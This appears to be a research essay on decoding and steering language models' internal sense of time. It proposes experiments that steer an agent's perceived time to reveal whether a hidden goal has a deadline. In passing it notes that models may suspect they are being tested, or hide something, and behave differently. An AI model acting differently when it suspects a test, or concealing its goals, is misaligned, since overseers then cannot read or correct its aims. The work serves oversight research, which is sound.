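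The models don't receive τ as an input. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict τ from the activation at a single token in two such models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. In LLaDA, R² was above 0.5 in every layer, at both blank and filled positions, and Dream showed a similar pattern. The share of blanks is visible in the input, so an untrained language model's activations might also carry some of this information. Comparing the trained models with untrained ones would show how much of the signal comes from training.

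To steer the models, the researchers divided progress into 100 levels and averaged the activations at each. They subtracted the average for the current level and added the average for another, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. The models became more confident in their predictions when steered towards a later stage and less confident when steered towards an earlier one. Random vectors of the same size changed the predictions about half as much, and in no consistent direction. Two dimensions were enough to reproduce the effect in LLaDA.

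The result fits the idea that the models use a signal of progress, but a simpler possibility is that the steering raised their confidence directly. Late in the process, most of the surrounding words are in place, so the remaining blanks are easier to predict. The average activations for late stages will therefore differ from those for early stages in confidence as well as in progress. This explanation is most plausible in the last layers, close to the output, which is where the steering worked best. The researchers didn't examine which words changed.

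Steering in early layers had little more effect than adding random vectors. When Rulli and colleagues intervened at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probes' readings at first moved away from the true value but had mostly returned to it by the final layers, except when the target was extreme. The later layers seem to recompute progress from the text. An agent whose transcript is full of timestamps and numbered steps might similarly correct a steered sense of time.

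### Supplying a clock from outside

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, took the opposite approach and fed the elapsed time straight into the activations. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary left-to-right model, and left its original weights unchanged. Their code for the number of elapsed seconds consists of 15 sines, 15 cosines and a logarithm. At many points in the network, that code determines two vectors, γ and β, which alter the activation:

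x becomes x + g(γx + β)

Here g is a learned vector that controls the strength of the change, and the multiplications are element by element. The researchers trained these connections, along with a small set of extra weights, on the correct answers to questions about time. The new parts made up 0.3% of the parameters.

Each question describes a situation in the prompt but leaves out how much time has passed. For example, a deadline is 60 minutes after the starting point and the job takes 20. There is still time to do the job if 30 minutes have passed, but not if 45 have, because only 15 are left. Other questions are about whether stored data has expired or a background job has finished. The model chooses from four actions.

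| Source of the elapsed time | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Hidden channel, true time | 93% |
| Hidden channel set to zero | 55% |
| Hidden channel, time from another question | 33% |
| Text in the prompt, with a separately trained model | 99% |

Giving the model a wrong time led to worse choices than giving it no time, because the model acted on the wrong time. When the wrong time called for a different action and that action was available, the model picked it in 88–92% of cases. When the prompt stated a wrong time and the hidden channel carried the right one, the model chose the action that fitted the hidden time in 91% of cases.

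This shows that a number injected into the activations can control decisions about deadlines. But the model learned to read that number from thousands of labelled examples, so the result gives no evidence that models develop a clock without such training, and Siavoshian and colleagues don't claim that they do. The model also didn't learn a fully general rule for comparing times. Its training had included questions about waiting for a usage quota to reset only in combination with other types. On questions about quotas alone, it was right 51% of the time, while a simple linear classifier given the elapsed time and features of the situation scored 71%.

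### What researchers have decoded and steered

| Quantity | Kind of model | Decoded? | Steered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters left in a line | Ordinary language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Yes | Yes, by changing the characters used |
| Progress through reasoning | Reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, as a fraction | Reasoning gets shorter, but possibly through word choice |
| Share of blanks filled | Diffusion models (LLaDA-1.5 and Dream) | Yes | Yes, with changes in confidence |
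| Elapsed seconds | Ordinary language model with an added channel | Not tested, since the researchers supplied it | Yes, after training |

The experiments on seconds, turns and token budgets, in negotiations and longer tasks, measured only the models' behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues suggest looking inside the models at the points where a deadline should affect a decision.

Turn limits might be the best place to start, because at least one model already handles them well and a researcher can change the limit without changing the conversation. Suppose an open model that is good at this task has exchanged four messages. It has one left if the limit is five and five left if the limit is nine. After eight messages with a limit of nine, it again has one left. In these three cases, a probe for messages used should read four, four and eight, and a probe for messages left should read one, five and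 one. The researcher would have to take the activations before the model writes the number down, and exclude the tokens that state the limit.

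## How could steering perceived time during a task reveal a deadline in a goal?

No published experiment appears to have steered a language model's sense of the date or remaining time during a multi-step task to see whether its plan changes. Eisenstadt and colleagues came closest by steering a model's apparent progress at strengths from 5 to 100 while it reasoned. But their tasks were maths problems, so the model never had to choose between a quick reward and a slow one, and they say they left multi-step planning unexplored. Siavoshian and colleagues changed decisions about deadlines, but each decision was the answer to a single multiple-choice question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work, partly because a model's representation of time may shift from turn to turn.

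What follows is therefore a proposed design. Its predictions come from arithmetic and from the results of neighbouring experiments, and nobody has tested them.

### Models with known goals

A researcher who steers a model with an unknown goal can't check whether the conclusion is right. The experiment should therefore start with harmless models whose goals the researcher has chosen. The earlier game would serve, in which an agent either collects 1 point per step or spends 3 steps building something that then earns 2 points per step. Let the agent run for 20 steps, and let each step last one simulated day. Three copies of the same model could then learn to maximise different totals:

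- the points that arrive before a fixed date, such as 11 June
- the points that arrive during the agent's first 20 steps
- all the points, whenever they arrive

Researchers can train the third model by running the simulation past the agent's last step and adding the later points to the agent's reward. In Carlsmith's terms, this model has a longer incentivized episode than one whose points stop counting at step 20.

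The training tasks should vary in setup time, payoffs and starting date. Otherwise the models may memorise a cut-off instead of planning, just as a year-switched model can react to a date without considering any future outcome. Testing the models on new setup times would show whether they plan. The test prompts shouldn't state the goal, because a model could then infer its deadline from the prompt.

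When the end is far away, all three models should build. This is useful because it reproduces, on a small scale, the safety problem of different goals leading to the same behaviour. A colleague who doesn't know which model is which could then try to identify them by steering alone.

### A direction for time

Steps are a better unit than minutes for a first experiment. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports that models misjudged durations by a factor of 5 to 10 in multi-step agent tasks. They also did no better than chance at judging which of two tasks would take longer when the tasks' apparent complexity was a poor guide. If a model has no usable sense of elapsed minutes, there is little to steer, but it can count the steps in its transcript.

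To find the direction, the researcher could apply distributed alignment search to pairs of transcripts that differ only in the number of steps used, such as 10 out of 20 and 16 out of 20. If the search succeeds, swapping the component along that direction should change the answers to simple questions:

| Question | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps are left? | 10 | 4 |
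| Can a five-step job still finish? | Yes | No |
| How many steps does the setup take? | 3 | 3 |

The second question matters because a model could repeat a new number without using it. The third checks whether the swap changed every number the model represents, not just the one for time.

It also matters which quantity the swap changes. An agent that thinks it has used 16 of its 20 steps expects points to count for only four more steps. If steering instead convinces it that the task will stop at step 14, it also expects to have four steps left to act, but it may still expect points up to step 20 to count.

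*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) scales steering strength to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a strength of 0.2 means a fifth of that length. For a test about deadlines, converting each strength into a number of remaining steps would be even better. If the agent answers "eight steps left" at one strength and "four" at another, the researcher can compare its choices with those predicted for a game with eight or four steps left. This conversion has to use the same starting point as the main test, because the same strength may have a different effect when 40 steps remain.

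When a transformer writes a new token, its attention layers read stored results from earlier tokens. Steering that begins halfway through a task leaves those results unchanged, so later tokens can still retrieve the true count. Eisenstadt and colleagues steered after all the attention layers, which kept their changes out of the stored results, but a test of planning requires later layers and tokens to use the new time. Rulli and colleagues steered every token so that no unaltered copy of the progress signal would remain. For an agent, a reasonable compromise is to reprocess the whole latest turn with steering on and leave the earlier turns unchanged, since they did happen earlier.

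### From building to collecting

Suppose the agent has used 10 of its 20 steps, has no unfinished project and can choose a new one. With 10 steps left, building earns 14 points and collecting earns 10. With 4 steps left, building earns 2 points and collecting earns 4. If the agent's goal ends with the task, steering it to perceive 4 steps left instead of 10 should therefore make it switch from building to collecting.

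A planner won't start a project once the steps left fall to twice the project's setup time. If an agent's perceived time left is eight steps, it should therefore still build a project that takes three steps to set up, but turn down one that takes five. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a vector that merely makes the agent hasty.

The researcher should score only tasks in which the steered time calls for a different choice, as in Siavoshian and colleagues' test with wrong times. For example, an agent with either 10 or eight steps left should build a three-step project, so its choice can't reveal whether steering between those counts worked.

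But a switch alone doesn't show that the goal has a deadline. In the ordinary game, the structure gives rewards only while the agent is running, so an agent with a timeless goal should also switch if the steering makes it expect to stop running in four steps.

The remedy is a version in which the structure goes on paying after the agent stops, say for another 20 steps. Collecting still requires the agent, so it stops when the agent does. These are the points from each option:

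| Steps the agent has left | Collect | Build, counting until the agent stops | Build, counting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 54 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 42 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with four steps left should collect if its goal covers only what happens before it stops acting, because collecting yields 4 by then and building yields 2. It should build if its goal has no deadline, because building eventually yields 42 and collecting still yields 4. The agent's belief about when it will stop acting is the same in both cases, so the difference in behavior comes from the goal.

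The last row shows how the test can fail if the steering is too strong. The agent perceives only two steps left, too few to finish the setup, so collecting is the better choice even under the timeless goal. The two goals lead to different choices only when the agent perceives three to five steps left. With a 10-step setup, that range widens to between 10 and 19 steps, so the steering can be much less precise.

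Ordinary impatience can't explain a switch to collecting in this version. Cutting the steps left from 10 to four lowers the value of collecting by 60%, from 10 points to 4, but lowers the value of building by only 22%, from 54 points to 42. The points that building loses are also the last to arrive, which an impatient agent values least. An impatient agent with a timeless goal would therefore, if anything, have more reason to build after the steering. The steering could still make the agent more impatient, as a vector built from short-term and long-term answers probably did in Mráz and Shenk's money questions. If it does, the model with the known timeless goal should also start collecting, which would reveal the problem.

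The agent also has to believe that the structure will keep producing points. The researcher should ask the agent, in a separate run, how many points each option will have produced by the time the agent stops and by 20 steps after that.

### What each goal predicts

Suppose now that it is 1 June, the agent has 10 steps left, and the date-based goal counts points for another 10 days. The researcher can steer the date six days forward, or steer the steps left from 10 to four. These are the choices that the three goals predict, starting from an agent that would otherwise build:

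| Goal counts points | Date moved 6 days later | Steps left cut to 4, structure stops with the agent | Steps left cut to 4, structure keeps paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 11 June | Collect | Collect | Build |
| During the agent's first 20 steps | Build | Collect | Collect |
| Whenever they arrive | Build | Collect | Build |

The middle column is the same for every goal, so steering the steps left in the ordinary game can't distinguish the goals, but the other two columns together can. In the last column, the agent with the date-based goal expects to stop after four days, but the structure would still produce points on seven of the 10 days that count. Building therefore earns 14 points and collecting earns 4.

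The first column assumes that the agent still has 10 steps left when its date changes. If the prompt says that the task ends on 11 June, the agent can infer that a later date means fewer steps, and all three goals may then lead to collecting. The instructions should give the length of the task in steps and not mention calendar dates.

### Other reasons to switch

Real transcripts contain timestamps and numbered steps, which may contradict the steered time. The model's later layers might then restore the written time, as later layers did after early steering in Rulli and colleagues' diffusion models. To test for this, the researcher can run the task with no written times, with times that match the steering, and with times that contradict it. Siavoshian and colleagues' model mostly followed the hidden time when the text contradicted it, but only after being trained to use that time, so an ordinary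 agent might well follow the text.

An agent might also notice the steering. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* tells a model that its internal processing of some numbered sentences may be altered, then adds a vector to every token of one sentence. One could adapt this by numbering the agent's turns, steering it during one of them and asking which turn, if any, was altered. The warning may itself make an agent suspicious, so this test belongs in separate runs.

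Steering can cause general damage, and a confused agent may drift towards collecting because it is the simpler option. The standard control is to steer with a random vector of the same length. Rulli and colleagues drew their random vectors from the natural spread of the model's activations before rescaling them. This is fairer than picking directions uniformly, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. One random vector isn't enough, since it could be unusually harmless or disruptive. Fadnavis and colleagues used at least 25 random subspaces for each comparison.

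They also measured how much their intervention harmed accuracy elsewhere. The drop in accuracy on date questions was 12.6 times the average drop across 240 prompts unrelated to calendars, which puts that average at about 3 percentage points. For an agent, it would be useful to count invalid actions, tool errors and mistakes in adding up the payoffs. It would also help to make the quick option more complicated to carry out in half of the tasks, so that confusion and a deadline push the agent in opposite directions.

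Steering the other way also helps check whether steering has damaged the agent. If the agent has four steps left in the ordinary game, steering it to think it has 10 should cause it to switch from collecting to the more ambitious task of building, which a damaged agent is unlikely to do.

Reversing the vector is less helpful with urgency, because the reverse of a hurried vector may be a calm one, and a calm agent may be more willing to build. The researcher also can't treat hurry as a proxy for time. Sehgal and colleagues conclude from their negotiation experiments that telling models the time left, urging them on and asking them to keep track of time are not interchangeable.

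*The Halt Vector* (2026) describes a related direction, in layer 18, that causes a reasoning model to stop thinking. Training the effect into the model's weights reduced its thinking by about 24% on five benchmarks, with about the same accuracy. Such a vector could make an agent settle for the quick option without changing its estimate of how many steps are left.

The researcher should compare the time vector with a stopping vector and an urgency vector of the same length. The urgency vector could come from texts that differ in how hurried they sound but give the same number of steps. A simpler control is to shift the perceived time by the same amount without crossing the point where the best choice changes. With a three-step setup, an agent steered from 30 steps left to 24 should keep building. If it starts to collect, the vector is probably changing the agent's mood or competence.

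Steering the perceived date could change whether an agent believes it is being tested, which might affect its behaviour whatever the goal's deadline. A sudden jump in the date could make the agent suspect a test, or it could take a later date as evidence that training is over. One control is to tell every agent, steered or not, that the task is a simulation, so that steering is less likely to add suspicion. Another is to change the clues about testing without steering the time, which shows how much that belief alone affects the choice. The researcher can also copy each run after the choice and ask the copy whether it thinks it is in a test. The answer should be reasonably trustworthy in harmless models, but not in a model that may be hiding something.

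### Simply telling the agent a different time

Researchers should pair every steering condition with a plain change to the stated date or step count. Some existing tasks make this easy. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) gives agents a choice between an early reward and a larger one for waiting, and reminds them at every step how many minutes have passed. A researcher could change only that reminder.

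If the agent collects when the text says it has four steps left, but keeps building when steering is supposed to have the same effect, then the game and the goal can produce the switch and the problem is in the steering. If steering works and the text doesn't, the agent may not believe the text, or the vector may be changing something other than time. With dates, the two methods may act on different things. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, a stated year often changed the year a model gave when asked but hardly changed its verb tenses.

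If both methods work equally well, steering adds little for a model that treats a date in its prompt as true. It would be more useful for models that detect a false date and change their behaviour in response.

The wording needs some care when the comparison is between a known end and no end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) provides a good model, with two nearly identical prompts for a game about contributing to a shared pot. One sets the length at 10 rounds. The other gives no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round. But that chance implies an average length of

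1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds

so the prompts differ in expected length as well as in whether the end is known. A 90% chance of continuing would give an average of 10. For a test of deadlines I would match the averages, since an agent that expects a shorter game already has a reason to avoid slow investments.

### How many runs?

An agent's choices vary from run to run, so the researcher has to decide in advance how large a change to look for. Suppose the unsteered agent collects in 50% of runs, because the tasks are close to the point where both options are equally good, and the steered one collects in 65%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p for their average, the number of runs needed in each condition is

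n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of experiments where nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.65 and p = 0.575, the square brackets contain 1.37 + 0.58, or 1.95. Squaring that gives about 3.81, and dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives about 170 runs per condition.

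The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Share collecting after steering (50% before) | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,600 |
| 60% | about 390 |
| 65% | about 170 |
| 80% | about 40 |

A few dozen runs would be enough to detect steering that fully reverses an agent's choice, so a pilot study can be small. Detecting weak steering or ruling out an effect takes more runs. Even if 170 runs per condition show no difference, the 95% confidence interval still extends about 11 percentage points either way.

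The most important comparison tests whether a model with a deadline responds to steering while a model without one doesn't. It needs more runs than the simple comparison because it compares two changes, each with its own noise. Detecting a 15-point difference between the changes takes about 340 runs in each of the four conditions. Testing five steering strengths, with a stricter 1% significance level for each, would raise the requirement for the simple comparison from 170 runs per condition to about 250.

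These calculations treat the runs as independent. A researcher learns less about agents in general from 10 attempts at the same task than from one attempt at each of 10 tasks. It is better to generate many combinations of setup time and payoff, and to use the same combinations with and without steering.

### What if the agent goes on building?

An unchanged plan could mean that the goal has no deadline, or that the agent doesn't plan around deadlines even when it knows about them. There is good evidence that many agents don't. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had language models run a football club for 20 simulated years. New facilities and youth training take years to bring benefits, so they make less sense as the end approaches. The paper compared how often each model took such actions in years 17 to 20 and in years 2 to 16.

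Claude Fable 5, which had the highest average score, cut them from 2.4 to 0.8 a season, and GPT-5.6 Terra cut them from 1.4 to 0.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building facilities in year 19. Across the 15 models, those that cut back more tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.58). The correlation was only about −0.3 within each of the three simulated worlds, so the exact figure is uncertain.

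If Gemini 3.5 Flash kept building after being steered towards year 19, we would learn almost nothing about its goal, because it also kept building when year 19 really came. The same result in Fable would be more surprising. Researchers should therefore let an agent's steps run out naturally before steering it, to see whether it changes its plan.

Correct answers about time don't show that a model will act on them either. In Wang and colleagues' game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 19 that its cash reserves were losing value and should go into young players, yet it finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent. A steered agent might likewise report that four steps remain and carry on as before.

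Other games show related weaknesses. *SidConArena* (2026) describes agents that made sensible-looking decisions at each turn of a bargaining game but didn't invest early enough to have much to convert into points at the end. A test that looks for an agent to stop investing near a deadline won't work if the agent never invests. *CEO-Bench* (2026) shortened its business simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise cash over that period, but none of the models tested finished with more than it started with.

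Models also differ in how much a likely ending affects their behavior. In the repeated games of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini quickly stopped cooperating when the game had a 75% chance of ending. OpenAI's model factored in how soon the game might end only about 30% of the time in that condition, and was much less likely to stop cooperating.

Some agents respond to a known end, but a researcher could misread their behaviour. *Theory of Scene* (2026) ran a 120-round simulation of a fishery in which agents share a stock of fish that regrows. Agents using its method kept the stock at full capacity until the final rounds and then exhausted it, which was the best plan because preserving the fish no longer had any value. Agents using two other methods exhausted theirs earlier through mismanagement. The share of surviving fisheries falls in both cases,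 so the researcher has to check when the stock ran out and how large it was beforehand to tell planning from failure.

A positive control is a case where the researcher knows the effect should appear. Here, the positive controls would be the models with known deadlines, steered with the same method and tested on the same tasks. If they don't switch from building to collecting, an unchanged plan in another model is very weak evidence that its goal has no deadline.

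A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model's goal has a deadline. For steering to reveal it, the model must represent the time, use that representation, allow the researcher to move it, and let the change reach its plan. If each of these has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four hold with a probability of

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

If the method has a 24% chance of working, with 80% power when it works and a 5% false alarm rate, the experiment would find no change in about 77% of cases where the goal has a deadline and 95% of cases where it doesn't. A null result would therefore raise the probability that the goal has no deadline only from 50% to about 55%. If positive controls raised the chance that the method works to 95%, the same null result would raise that probability from 50% to about 80%.

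That conclusion also assumes that the method works as well in the model under investigation as in the controls. Different training could have changed the direction for time, or made the agent better at noticing a false date. Before drawing conclusions from the model's failure to switch, the researcher would have to repeat the simple questions about steps and deadlines in that model and check that it plans for a real ending.
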